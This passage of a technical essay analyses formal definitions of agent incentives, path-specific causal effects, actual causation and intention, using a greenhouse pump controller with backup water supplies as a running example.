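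$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_1}] - \mathbb{E}[U] = 1 - 0.9 = 0.1.$$

The controller therefore has an instrumental control incentive on groundwater that it will never draw.

This fits Carey's description of the concept, which covers variables that an agent has both a need and a means to influence. The controller would benefit from groundwater on the days when the mains fail, and it has a pump. It fits less well with the essay by Everitt and colleagues, which describes variables that the agent is able and willing to control, because the controller is able to draw groundwater but unwilling to pay for it. The nested counterfactual leaves out the price because the price depends on the command, which hasn't changed.

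From this finding, a designer can still learn that groundwater would be worth having if it were free, and that a cheaper pump might change the controller's behavior. In case C, the difference of 0.1 is also the highest price at which pumping is worthwhile, but we can't generally interpret the difference as a price. In case A with the same mains, the controller pumps if the cost is 0.05, and losing the groundwater then leaves it 1 worse off. If the pumping cost rises to 0.2, the controller leaves the pump off, and gaining the groundwater would add only 0.1. The size of the difference changes abruptly when the controller changes its policy, even though only the electricity price has changed.

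The direction of the difference can change too. Carey at one point says the incentive means that the altered variable would reduce the agent's performance. The formula requires only that performance differ, and in case C with a cost of 0.2, performance improves.

The incentive also depends on what the agent observes. At the same cost of 0.2, a controller in case C that has an outage alarm pumps only during outages. During an outage, losing the groundwater would reduce utility from 0.8 to −0.2, a difference of 1. On other days the mains are running, and adding groundwater would make no difference. The controller therefore has an incentive to control the groundwater during outages but not on other days. Without an alarm, it has a single incentive of 0.1, averaged over both kinds of day.

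### What a diagram can rule out

These calculations all used the functions, but designers often know only which variables influence which, so it would be useful to find incentives from the diagram alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. A directed path follows the arrows, and this one may end at $X$.

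The diagram of the program that recommends posts admits an incentive on the influenced opinions because they lie on a directed path from the posts to the clicks. It doesn't admit one on the user's original opinions, because the posts come later. Value of control needs only a directed path from the variable to utility after we remove arrows from observations that the agent can ignore without loss. The user's original opinions meet that condition, so the program might benefit from controlling them if it could.

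An agent has no incentive to control $X$ if there is no directed path from $D$ through $X$ to $U$. The proof uses the fact that, without such a path, either no directed path leads from $D$ to $X$ or none leads from $X$ to $U$.

If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, changing the decision never changes $X$, so $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$ for every setting $\varepsilon$ of the random inputs. Setting $X$ to the value it already has changes nothing else, so $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$.

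Suppose instead that no path leads from $X$ to $U$. Then $U_x(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$ for every value $x$, including $X_d(\varepsilon)$, so again $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$.

The two sides of the definition are therefore equal on every day, and their averages are equal under every policy. This part of the theorem, called soundness, holds for any functions and probabilities.

The other part, completeness, means that no better test could be based on the diagram alone. To prove this, we need one model with the incentive for any diagram that has such a path. In our model, every variable on the path copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is 0. If $D$ can be 0 or 1, then $U = D$, and the only optimal policy is $D = 1$, with utility 1. Under $d = 0$, $X$ would have been 0. If we set $X$ to that value, the variables after it copy the 0 and utility falls to 0,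 so the incentive is present.

For a set of variables, Carey shows that at least one must lie on a directed path from $D$ to $U$. The proof is similar. Variables that don't depend on the decision keep their values, and changing variables that don't lead to utility doesn't affect utility.

A diagram admits an incentive if some choice of functions and probabilities produces it. For case A, the completeness proof sets $X = D$, $U = X$ and $B = 0$, which describes a greenhouse with the mains disconnected. The proof therefore produces the incentive by removing the backup. This is allowed because the diagram doesn't specify whether the mains work, but the proof doesn't establish whether the incentive exists in a greenhouse where they do.

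Cases A and D have the same diagram apart from the name of the second supply, with two arrows leaving $D$ and one arrow entering $U$ from each supply. In case A, the groundwater alone is worth 1 to a controller that pumps, but in case D it is worth nothing. The additive variant also has this diagram. A rule that uses only the arrows can't give the right answer for all three, because the arrows don't show whether the second supply rises or falls with the command, or how the two supplies combine.

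### Why backups are an awkward exception

A modeller might still hope that an incentive is usually present when the diagram admits one. Researchers who infer causes from data often make a similar assumption, called faithfulness, that two variables are independent in the data only if the graph implies it. This excludes cases where two variables are connected but the influences along different routes happen to cancel exactly.

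A mathematical argument for the assumption draws on a 1995 result by Christopher Meek, which Carey cites. In almost all models with a given graph, variables joined by a path along which information can flow are dependent. "Almost all" means that if we drew the probabilities at random from a continuous range, the chance of an exact cancellation would be zero. For example, the total effect in cases A, B and C is $1 - r$, which is zero only when $r = 1$. If we picked $r$ at random between 0 and 1, the chance of picking exactly 1 would be zero. Carey suggests that a similar argument might show how often incentives are present when the diagram allows them, but notes that this has yet to be established.

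Such a result would help little with backups, because nobody picks $r$ at random. An engineer installs a backup so that the plants get water whether or not the pump runs. In the additive variant, the mains supply exactly the unit of water that the well doesn't, so the command and the utility are independent even though two routes connect them. Faithfulness excludes this exact cancellation as a coincidence, but the engineer intended it.

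Real backups are never perfect, so $r$ is always slightly below 1 and faithfulness holds, but this is hard to use in practice. Suppose the mains work 999 days in 1,000, and we toss a coin every morning to decide whether to pump. The plants go dry only when the pump is off and the mains fail. This happens once in 2,000 days on average, so we would wait about five and a half years for the first evidence that the command matters.

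Even a small incentive may be harmful. If pumping carries no penalty, a controller that knows its model will pump every day for an advantage of 0.001. The definition requires only that the two averages differ, so it doesn't distinguish this incentive from one a thousand times larger. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results don't help compare the strengths of incentives.

A designer can therefore rule out the incentive when there is no path, whatever the mains, the well and the prices are like. When there is a path, the designer still needs to look at the functions to tell whether the incentive exists, and they matter a great deal in a system with backups.

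### The same learner in two diagrams

Even whether a path exists depends on what the modeller treats as the agent. Carey gives an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano about Q-learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards how to act. The program estimates a score $q(s, d)$, the reward it can expect if it makes decision $d$ in state $s$, and chooses the decision with the highest score.

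Suppose the decision affects the next state of the environment, which affects the reward. If we treat the whole program as an agent that maximizes reward, the next state lies on a directed path from the decision to utility. So the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state, which matches the common view that such programs may benefit from shaping their future environment.

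We could instead treat only the part that chooses the decision as the agent. It aims for a high score, which depends only on the present state and the decision. The decision still affects the next state, but no arrow leads from the next state to the score. The next state is now a side effect, and the diagram rules out an incentive to control it. The program, its decisions and its influence on the environment have not changed. As Carey points out, any harmful influence on the next state may still be finely tuned to the agent's objective.

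The greenhouse controller could work this way too. Suppose an engineer studies last year's records for case C and writes two scores into the controller's memory, 1 for pumping and 0.9 for not pumping. The controller chooses the command with the higher score, so it still pumps every morning. If its utility is the score, groundwater no longer lies between the command and utility, so there is no instrumental control incentive on groundwater. The total effect is the same as before, since pumping raises the score by $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, just as it raises the average watering by 0.1. The total effect therefore doesn't show that groundwater is the reason the controller pumps.

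Carey notes that the same variables would meet the graphical criterion if we tried to solve the problem by adding the part that learns the scores as a second agent, whose goal is to predict rewards accurately. Another approach is to find deeper rules for deciding which variables count as decisions, but the rules proposed so far still depend on how the modeller divides the system into physical variables and mechanisms.

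Everitt and colleagues describe the same difficulty for programs in which one part, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the environment, although it doesn't meet the definition. They suggest using the criterion for a single decision only when no other mechanism would adapt to the change being considered. The engineer's scores fail this condition if the engineer updates them every year. If the well water turned salty and began to kill the plants, the next year's records would show it, the score for pumping would fall and the controller would stop pumping. The controller's behavior therefore depends on how the groundwater affects the plants, but through the yearly update, which the diagram of a single morning leaves out.

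## The path-specific view: holding the backup where it was

With perfect mains, the nested counterfactual shows no loss in case B, because the sensor opens the mains valve as soon as the groundwater is gone. To find the groundwater's own effect on the plants, we have to cut it off from them while the sensor still registers a full pipe.

Pearl's 2001 paper on direct and indirect effects defines changes of this kind. An ordinary intervention gives a variable a new value, which then reaches everything the variable affects. Pearl's construction treats each arrow separately, so one arrow out of the groundwater can carry the new value while another carries the old one.

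### Choosing the arrows

The construction needs a reference decision $d^*$, a new decision $d$ and a set $g$ of arrows that will pass on the change. Every other arrow carries its reference value, which is the value that the variable at its tail would have had under $d^*$ with the same random inputs. The direct causes of a variable $V$ therefore fall into two groups: $pa(g)$, whose arrows into $V$ belong to $g$, and $pa(\bar g)$, whose arrows don't. The function $f_V$ becomes

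$$f_V^*(pa(g), \varepsilon) = f_V\big(pa(g),\ pa(\bar g)_{d^*}(\varepsilon),\ \varepsilon\big),$$

with the second group fixed at its reference values. The path-specific effect is the total effect of changing $D$ from $d^*$ to $d$ in the model with these new functions.

Case B has four arrows: $D \to X$, $X \to U$, $X \to B$ and $B \to U$. Suppose the mains are perfect and the reference is pumping, so $d^* = 1$. On the reference day $X = 1$, $B = 0$ and $U = 1$. We want only the route $D \to X \to U$ to carry the change, so $g$ contains the first two arrows.

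The function for the groundwater is still $X = D$. The sensor's arrow is not in $g$, so the mains respond to the reference value of the groundwater, and $B = 1 - 1 = 0$ whatever the value of $X$. The plants receive the new groundwater and the reference value of the mains, so $U = \max(X, 0) = X$. If we change $D$ from 1 to 0, utility falls from 1 to 0. It would fall by the same amount with unreliable mains, because the valve never opens.

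Holding the backup where it was is different from switching it off. Suppose the well is dry one day in ten, so the mains already run on those days even though the controller pumps. When the change passes along $D \to X \to U$ alone, the mains stay off on the nine good days and on during the dry one, so the average loss is 0.9. Pearl draws a similar distinction for the drug that causes headaches. Removing this side effect doesn't mean setting headaches to zero, because patients also get headaches for other reasons.

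The natural indirect effect is a special case of a path-specific effect. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) describe it as the effect along every arrow except the direct one from the decision to the outcome. For the indirect effect through $X$, we include every arrow except those from $D$ to variables other than $X$. Changing the decision to $d$ along only the included arrows gives $U_{X_d}$.

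In case A, the command has its own arrow to the mains valve. The natural indirect effect through $X$ excludes that arrow, which leaves $D \to X \to U$ as the only route for the change, so the path-specific loss is 1, as before. In case B, $D \to X$ is the only arrow that leaves $D$, so the natural indirect effect through $X$ equals the total effect, and the loss is $1 - r$. To get a loss of 1 here, we have to separate two routes that both run through the groundwater.

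### Starting from the other command

Now suppose the reference is not pumping, $d^* = 0$. The pipe is empty on the reference day, so the mains run whenever they work and $B = R$. Changing $D$ to 1 along $D \to X \to U$ brings up groundwater while the mains keep running, which raises average utility from $r$ to 1, a gain of $1 - r$. With perfect mains ($r = 1$), the effect along this path is 1 if the reference is pumping and 0 if it is not pumping, although the causal graph is the same.

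| Case | Nested counterfactual, from pumping: loss | $D \to X \to U$ alone, from pumping: loss | $D \to X \to U$ alone, from not pumping: gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | $1 - r$ |
| B | $1 - r$ | 1 | $1 - r$ |
| C | $1 - r$ | $1 - r$ | $1 - r$ |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In Case D, by contrast, losing the groundwater does no harm while the tank is open, but if the controller isn't pumping, groundwater alone would raise utility from 0 to 1.

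Weinberger calls the effects in the two directions "sufficient" and "necessary". A sufficient effect is measured by adding the treatment while keeping the other route as it was without the treatment. A necessary effect is measured by removing the treatment while keeping the other route as it was with it. The sufficient effect is relevant to a woman who doesn't take the birth-control pill and wonders what it would do to her risk of thrombosis if her chance of pregnancy stayed the same. The necessary effect is relevant to a woman who takes the pill and wonders what it is doing to her risk now. With perfect mains, the groundwater has a necessary effect of 1 and a sufficient effect of 0 in case B, and the reverse in case D.

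The effects of separate routes don't generally add up to the total. In case B with $r = 0.9$, changing from not pumping to pumping raises average utility by 0.1. The groundwater route alone contributes 0.1. The mains route alone contributes −0.9, because the valve shuts while the plants still get no groundwater. The sum is −0.8. Pearl found that the total equals either the direct or the indirect effect minus the other computed for the reverse change. This also works for the two routes here. When the change is from pumping to not pumping, the mains route contributes 0 because the plants still have groundwater, so the total is $0.1 - 0 = 0.1$. Weinberger (2022), in *Path-Specific Discrimination*, therefore warns against reading such effects as independent shares of the total. Each effect describes what happens when a particular change is transmitted along some routes and not others.

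To define an incentive using these effects, we need a way to choose the reference. If there is only one optimal policy, it can determine the reference, as it does for the nested counterfactual. But when pumping is free and the mains are perfect, every policy is optimal, so optimality doesn't decide between 1 and 0. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) builds training objectives from path-specific effects and lets the designer choose a default action. This makes the choice explicit, but the answer then depends partly on the designer.

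### Can the mains really stay off?

In case B, neither command leaves the pipe empty with the valve shut, and a jammed pump alone doesn't either. That happens only if the pump fails and either the sensor or the valve fails at the same time. The sensor is there to prevent this state, so a loss of 1 seems a strange measure of what the controller stands to lose.

Pearl defends such quantities on the grounds that people sometimes block a single route. For example, a firm considering hiding a decision from a competitor may want to know what the decision would achieve without the competitor's reaction. It cannot find this out by comparing an open decision with no decision. Secrecy blocks one arrow while the others keep working. The engineer could do much the same to the greenhouse by stopping the pump and sending the sensor the signal for a full pipe.

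Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, generalize this kind of trick into an experimental method they call counterfactual randomization. In one of their examples, auditors want to know whether software that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage penalizes certain car colors. Color might also affect speed, because other drivers react to it, so the auditors change the car's color only in the footage. If they turn a blue car red, the software processes a red car but the other drivers reacted to a blue one, so any difference in tickets comes from the software's response to color. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) also lists such selective changes among an experimenter's capabilities, alongside observation and ordinary randomization.

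The engineer can therefore bring about the dry greenhouse, but the controller cannot. The path-specific loss measures what the groundwater does for the plants while the valve stays shut, even on days when the total effect of pumping is zero. It doesn't give the controller a reason to pump, because the sensor will still respond if the controller stops.

### What experiments can establish

The engineer's trick also relies on a pump that always responds correctly to commands. Pearl's 2001 paper left open which path-specific effects we can calculate when we know the diagram but have to learn the functions from data. Avin and colleagues answered this question in 2005, assuming that the random inputs are independent and that we have the results of every experiment that sets variables to chosen values.

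Even then, the experiments cannot determine the effect along $g$ if arrows in $g$ lead from the decision to some other variable $W$ and from $W$ to the outcome, while another directed path from $W$ to the outcome uses an excluded arrow. Avin and colleagues call $W$ a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story, because it has to behave as if the decision had one value along one path and a different value along the other. If there is no such variable, the experiments are enough.

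Case B has this structure. The groundwater feeds a chosen route, $X \to U$, and an excluded one, $X \to B \to U$. In case A, the routes divide at $D$, which the experimenter sets, so there is no witness. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states this requirement as a rule that each arrow leaving the decision may carry only one value. Case A satisfies the rule because $D \to X$ can carry "off" while $D \to B$ carries "pump". Case B breaks it because $D \to X$ would have to carry "off" for the plants and "pump" for the sensor.

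Avin and colleagues prove the negative half of their result with two models that agree on every experiment. Their functions carry over to two greenhouses with perfect mains, the wiring of case B and erratic pumps. There are three equally common kinds of day:

| Kind of day | First greenhouse: groundwater with pump off / on | Second greenhouse: groundwater with pump off / on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes / no | yes / yes |
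| 2 | no / yes | no / yes |
| 3 | no / yes | no / no |

In both greenhouses, groundwater comes up on two days in three with the command and one day in three without it. The plants always get water, and for any groundwater level we set in the pipe, the mains respond the same way in both greenhouses. But along $D \to X \to U$, starting from pumping, the plants go dry on days when groundwater comes up only with the command. This happens on two days in three in the first greenhouse and one in three in the second, so the losses are 2/3 and 1/3.

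Sending the sensor a false signal doesn't help. On a day with the pump off, the engineer would need to send the reading the pipe would have given with the pump on, which nobody knows. Raghavan and Bareinboim trace this limit to each unit being able to go through a mechanism only once. No experiment can sample a combination that requires the same variable under two conditions.

The problem disappears with the wiring of case A. The command keeps the mains shut, so utility averages 2/3 with the pump on, and 1/3 if the plants get the groundwater they would have had with the pump off. The loss is 1/3 in both greenhouses, and ordinary experiments reveal it.

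The theorem rules out a formula for the loss that works for every model with the diagram, but experiments may still determine the loss in a particular greenhouse. In case B with perfect mains, let $p_1$ be the probability of groundwater with the command and $p_0$ the probability without it, where $p_1 \ge p_0$. The loss must lie between $p_1 - p_0$ and the smaller of $p_1$ and $1 - p_0$. This range is 1/3 to 2/3 for the erratic pumps, and 0.98 to 0.99 for a pump with $p_1 = 0.99$ and $p_0 = 0.01$. If groundwater never comes up without the command, both limits equal $p_1$, so the loss is exactly $p_1$.

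Some medical treatments act as backups in the same way as the mains in case B. Avin and colleagues consider AZT, a drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, which, like the mains, start when something goes wrong. To see how AZT and antibiotics interact, we might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so it is a recanting witness, and we cannot generally answer this question from trials. We can answer the corresponding question about painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

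*Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) shows that a group of variables linked by hidden common causes can act as the recanting witness. If unrecorded droughts affected both the well and the mains, the diagram of case A would no longer guarantee an answer either. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still describes effects that involve a recanting witness as generally impossible to estimate without stronger assumptions.

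This limit doesn't affect an engineer who designed the greenhouse and knows its functions, because she can calculate what the modified model would do. Farquhar and colleagues point out that simulated environments can also supply the missing assumptions. Avin and colleagues say that linear models are another exception. The limit matters when someone has to learn how the system works from trials, as with patients, and the backup responds to the variable whose contribution they want to isolate.

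### A backup that never changes

Case C needs no experiment of this kind, but we learn little about it from the path-specific effect. Since $B = R$ under either reference, adding or removing groundwater makes no difference when the mains are perfect. We have to set the mains to 0, a value they never take, to see what groundwater can do for the plants.

The controlled direct effect allows this. It measures the effect of one variable on another while everything else that feeds the outcome stays at a value we choose. For the groundwater, with the mains held at $b$, it is

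$$CDE_b = \max(1, b) - \max(0, b) = 1 - b.$$

The groundwater is worth 1 with the mains forced off and 0 with them forced on. When the mains are unreliable, the path-specific effect in case C is the average of these two values, weighted by how often each state occurs: $r \times 0 + (1 - r) \times 1 = 1 - r$. At $r = 1$, the effect is 0 because the state in which groundwater matters has no weight.

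Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. If we start from no treatment and hold the aspirin at zero, the treatment has no natural direct effect. If we fix the aspirin at some other level, the treatment has a controlled direct effect. For this patient, we could also find the effect by starting from treatment, because the aspirin is then present, but reversing the reference in this way doesn't help in case C.

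The controlled effect can distinguish two greenhouses that have the same total effect. With the mains off, the groundwater is worth 1 in case C, while in the greenhouse whose pump empties into a ditch it is worth 0 at any setting of the mains. But Weinberger objects that there is a controlled direct effect for each value at which the other variable could be held, and that choosing among them seems arbitrary. With the mains (or the tank) forced off, the groundwater is also worth 1 in all four of our cases, because the calculation uses only the function for $U$ and leaves out what turns the second supply on.

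### Contingencies and actual causes

In *Causes and Explanations*, the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl use similar settings to decide whether one event caused another on a particular occasion. They argue that an effect need not depend on its cause as things stand, as long as it does under certain contingencies. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) applies this to a forest fire with two causes, lightning and an arsonist's match. The fire depends on the lightning if the arsonist doesn't drop the match. In case C, the watering likewise depends on the groundwater if the mains are off, so the groundwater counts as a cause.

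Such a test can wrongly detect influence that a variable could have but doesn't. Suppose the ditch has a gate that could send its water to the plants, but nobody ever opens it. Under the contingency that the gate is open and the mains are off, the watering depends on the pump, even though all the pumped water actually runs away down the ditch.

Halpern and Pearl therefore restrict the contingencies. An early version of *Causes and Explanations* already required that the outcome still occur under the contingency when variables along the causal path keep their actual values. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) shows how this works for an assassin who poisons a drink while a backup stands ready to do so. The victim's death depends on the backup's readiness only if we stop the first assassin. But the backup did not poison the drink, and if we hold that fixed as well, the victim lives. The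 backup's readiness is therefore not a cause of the death. By the same reasoning, in case B, working mains that are shut don't cause the watering on a day when the controller pumps.

This was still too permissive. Halpern (2008) recounts in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample in 2003, and that the 2005 version of the definition added a constraint. The outcome must also still occur when only part of the contingency is in place. That deals with the ditch, because if we turn off the mains but leave the gate shut, the plants go dry even though the pump is running. Halpern argues that structural equations alone still can't settle every case, and adds a theory of what normally happens. The answer then depends partly on whether it is normal or far-fetched for the mains to be off.

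Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a simpler rule that allows only contingencies that freeze variables at their actual values. When the controller pumps in case B, the mains are off, and freezing them there makes the watering depend on the groundwater, just as the path-specific effect does when the reference is pumping. In case C, the mains are on, so the groundwater is a cause only together with the mains.

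## The reasons view: would the agent still act if the result were guaranteed?

When the controller pumps, it brings up groundwater, waters the plants, runs up a bill and, in case A, shuts the mains valve. We can test whether one of these effects is its reason for pumping by imagining that the effect is guaranteed and checking whether pumping is still better than leaving the pump off. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants. If they were sure to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so their growth is her reason for watering them.

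This test of intention separates aims from side effects. In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to light the fire if the money were guaranteed, but he would still want to light it if the car's destruction were guaranteed. He therefore intended to get the money but didn't intend to destroy the car.

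### From one effect to a set of effects

The formal version goes back to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, which lets them work out what it would do if its action had no influence on some outcome. Let $\pi$ be the policy the agent follows, $\pi'$ an alternative and $\mathbf{Z}$ a set of variables. The agent intends to affect the variables in $\mathbf{Z}$ if

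$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U_{\mathbf{Z}_{\pi}}]$$

and no smaller set within $\mathbf{Z}$ satisfies the same inequality. On the right, the agent follows the alternative policy, but the variables in $\mathbf{Z}$ take the values that $\pi$ would have given them. If this is at least as good as following $\pi$, the agent no longer needs $\pi$.

The definition uses sets because an agent can have several reasons at once. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb to kill two people, and each death is worth 50 to him. If one victim were about to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so checking the deaths one at a time would suggest that he intends neither. If both deaths were guaranteed, he would have no reason to plant it, so the definition counts both as intended. In general, a variable counts as intended if it belongs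 to some smallest set of variables whose outcomes, if guaranteed, would remove the need to act. Requiring the smallest set excludes side effects.

### What the agent could have done instead

The answer also depends on which other actions the agent's action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a reference set of actions, which need not include everything the agent could do. In one of their examples, a man chooses between two jobs. Both pay the same, which is worth 5 to him, and working is worth −1. The first job would impress his girlfriend, worth 3, and the second would please his parents, worth 2. He takes the first job, for a total of 7.

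When the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. Guaranteeing only the money would give him 5 without working, and guaranteeing only her admiration would give him 3, but guaranteeing both would give him 8. When the alternative is the second job, which is a backup for the money, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money anyway.

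The greenhouse has the same ambiguity. Suppose case A, with perfect mains, also has a third command that shuts off both supplies. Compared with shutting off both, the controller pumps in order to bring up groundwater, because the plants would go dry without it and wouldn't need the pump if it were guaranteed. Compared with leaving the pump off and letting the mains run, pumping has no advantage to explain, so there is no intention. There is also no intention if the reference set contains both alternatives, because running the mains is already as good as pumping, even with nothing guaranteed.

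Including every alternative can also cause problems. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist, Daniel, who values schools and clinics equally. He funds a program that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics instead of one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each program has an overhead of 1, so the one he chooses is worth 8. If the 5 schools were guaranteed, the other program would be worth 9 and he would switch. The schools alone therefore form a smallest set, so the clinics don't count as intended, which seems wrong. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, he intends to support both.

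The calculations below use not pumping as the reference policy because the controller decides each morning whether to pump. They include any response by the backup.

### The days on which the groundwater matters

Ward and colleagues narrow Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's inequality from variables to particular outcomes in particular circumstances, where a circumstance is one setting of the model's random inputs. In their example, a program recommends videos and is rewarded when the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running. The program still gets its reward, but it doesn't intentionally cause the watching, because it would have been rewarded whatever it recommended.

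Their definition guarantees each variable's outcome only in a chosen set of circumstances, which must also be as small as possible. Suppose the mains in case A work 99 days in 100 and pumping is free. Pumping then gives an expected utility of 1, and not pumping gives 0.99. If we guarantee groundwater every day, leaving the pump off also gives 1. But the mains would have watered the plants on 99 of those days anyway, so we can drop those days from the guarantee without lowering utility. We can't drop the remaining day, because utility would fall back to 0.99.

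The controller therefore brings up groundwater intentionally only on the 1 percent of days when the mains would have failed. On the other days it gives the same command and brings up the same water, but not intentionally. This sounds odd, since the controller can't tell the days apart, but it is less odd if we think of pumping as insurance, which people buy every year because of the few years when they would need it.

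Cases B and C give the same result. In all three cases, the probability of the intended circumstances is $1 - r$, which is also the total effect of pumping. This equality depends on a second supply having no value once the first has arrived. In the additive variant of case A, where $U = X + B$, guaranteeing groundwater only on days when the mains work would raise the average from 0.99 to 1.98, which is more than enough to replace pumping. Guaranteeing it only on outage days would be just enough. Each kind of day is therefore a smallest set by itself, so the controller brings up groundwater intentionally every day, although the total effect is still only 0.01.

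### Granting an effect and taking it away

The question so far has been what we would have to give the worse policy to make it as good as the better one. We could also ask what we would have to take from the better policy to make it as bad as the worse one. Carey calls the two concepts additive and subtractive intent. Both require that the alternative be strictly worse to begin with, so that $\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]$. Additive intent is present on the members of a smallest set $\mathbf{Z}$ such that

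$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U_{\mathbf{Z}_{\pi}}] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U],$$

and subtractive intent on the members of a smallest set such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{\mathbf{Z}_{\pi'}}] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U].$$

Additive intent is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's concept with one condition made explicit. In their version, if the alternative is already as good as the chosen policy, the empty set satisfies the inequality, so no nonempty set can be minimal.

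With perfect mains, neither command is worse than the other in cases A, B and C, so there is no intent of either sort. The nested counterfactual gives a different result in case A, where a pumping controller would lose a full point if its groundwater disappeared.

When the mains work 99 days in 100, the controller intends the groundwater in both senses in all three cases. Granting groundwater to a controller that isn't pumping raises its average from 0.99 to 1. Taking groundwater from a controller that is pumping lowers its average from 1 to 0 in case A and to 0.99 in cases B and C. Neither result is above the 0.99 it would get by not pumping. The controller doesn't intend the mains in any of the cases. In case A, for example, granting the shut valve to a controller that isn't pumping would leave the plants with no water.

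Case D, which has two water supplies, shows how the two concepts differ. If the controller doesn't give the command, granting either the groundwater or the tank water is enough to water the plants. If it does give the command, we have to take away both supplies to keep the plants from being watered.

The pattern reverses when an act has two effects and both are required. Suppose one command starts a water pump and a fertilizer doser, and the plants need both to survive, so that $X = D$, $Y = D$ and $U = \min(X, Y)$. Guaranteeing only the water wouldn't save the plants without the command, because they would still lack fertilizer, but removing only the water would kill them even with the command.

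| Case | Smallest sets for additive intent | Smallest sets for subtractive intent |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, $r = 1$ | none | none |
| A, B and C, $r = 0.99$ | $\{X\}$ | $\{X\}$ |
| D, either supply is enough | $\{X\}$ and $\{Y\}$ | $\{X, Y\}$ |
| Both effects required | $\{X, Y\}$ | $\{X\}$ and $\{Y\}$ |

The table leaves out utility itself, which forms a smallest set whenever one policy is better than the other.

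In case D, an engineer can therefore remove the controller's reason to give the command by providing either supply some other way, or by cutting off both. Each supply belongs to a smallest set under either concept of intent, whereas a list of instrumental control incentives on single variables would omit both supplies.

If the tank works only nine days in ten, granting the tank water yields 0.9, less than the 1 the controller gets by giving the command. Additive intent then applies to the groundwater alone. Subtractive intent still applies only to the groundwater and tank water together, because removing just the groundwater lowers utility from 1 to 0.9. The alternative of giving no command yields 0. An instrumental control incentive requires only that utility change, but as Carey points out, subtractive intent requires it to fall to the level of the alternative.

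The stricter threshold also resolves an earlier puzzle. In case C, where the mains work nine days in ten and pumping costs 0.2, the controller leaves the pump off, yet it had an instrumental control incentive on groundwater it would never draw. Under the stricter threshold, it has no intent to affect the groundwater. Not pumping, the chosen policy, is worth 0.9, and pumping is worth 0.8. Pumping without getting groundwater would average 0.7, which doesn't reach 0.9. Not pumping but getting groundwater anyway would average 1, which is not below 0.8. The controller leaves the pump off to save electricity, and the bill passes both tests. Pumping without the bill would be worth 1, and not pumping but still being billed would be worth only 0.7.

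Carey proves that both sorts of intent are possible in exactly the diagrams that admit an instrumental control incentive, so we can't tell from the diagram alone whether a backup has removed a reason to act either.

The two concepts also differ in that an instrumental control incentive depends on how the world is, while intention depends on how the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with an old example in which Louis, on his way to murder his uncle, nervously loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill the pedestrian. Likewise, if the mains never fail but the controller's model has $r = 0.99$, the controller intends to bring up groundwater even though this will never make a difference. If its model has $r = 1$ but the mains sometimes fail, the controller may save the plants without intending to.

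### Does an intended outcome depend on the decision?

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. If the alternative policy would have produced the same outcome in the same circumstance, guaranteeing the outcome there would change nothing. We could then drop that circumstance from the set, but a smallest set has nothing we can drop. The alternative must therefore have produced a different outcome, so the outcome would not have happened but for the decision.

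This simple test for causes works in the cases above, even though backups normally defeat it, because the definition has already removed the days on which the backup would have stepped in. In case A with $r = 0.99$, the controller waters the plants intentionally on an outage day, because they would have gone dry without the command. On any other day, it does not water them intentionally, because they would have had mains water anyway.

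The theorem holds in only one direction, although Carey describes it as an equivalence. On a day when the mains work, pumping in case A is still an actual cause of the watering under Halpern's later rule, because that rule lets us hold the mains in their actual state, off. Yet the controller doesn't intend the watering on that day, and if the mains never fail, it never intends the watering even though pumping causes it every day.

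The but-for step can fail, however, when a backup holds a quantity steady and the agent needs it steady. In the additive variant of case A, with perfect mains, let $T = X + B$ be the total amount of water. Suppose the plants are worth 1 if they get exactly one unit and nothing if they get two, because the excess rots their roots. Suppose also that the groundwater contains minerals worth another 0.5. Pumping then yields 1.5, and not pumping yields 1.

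| What we guarantee while the pump is off | Groundwater | Total water | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $X$ | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| $T$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $X$ and $T$ | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

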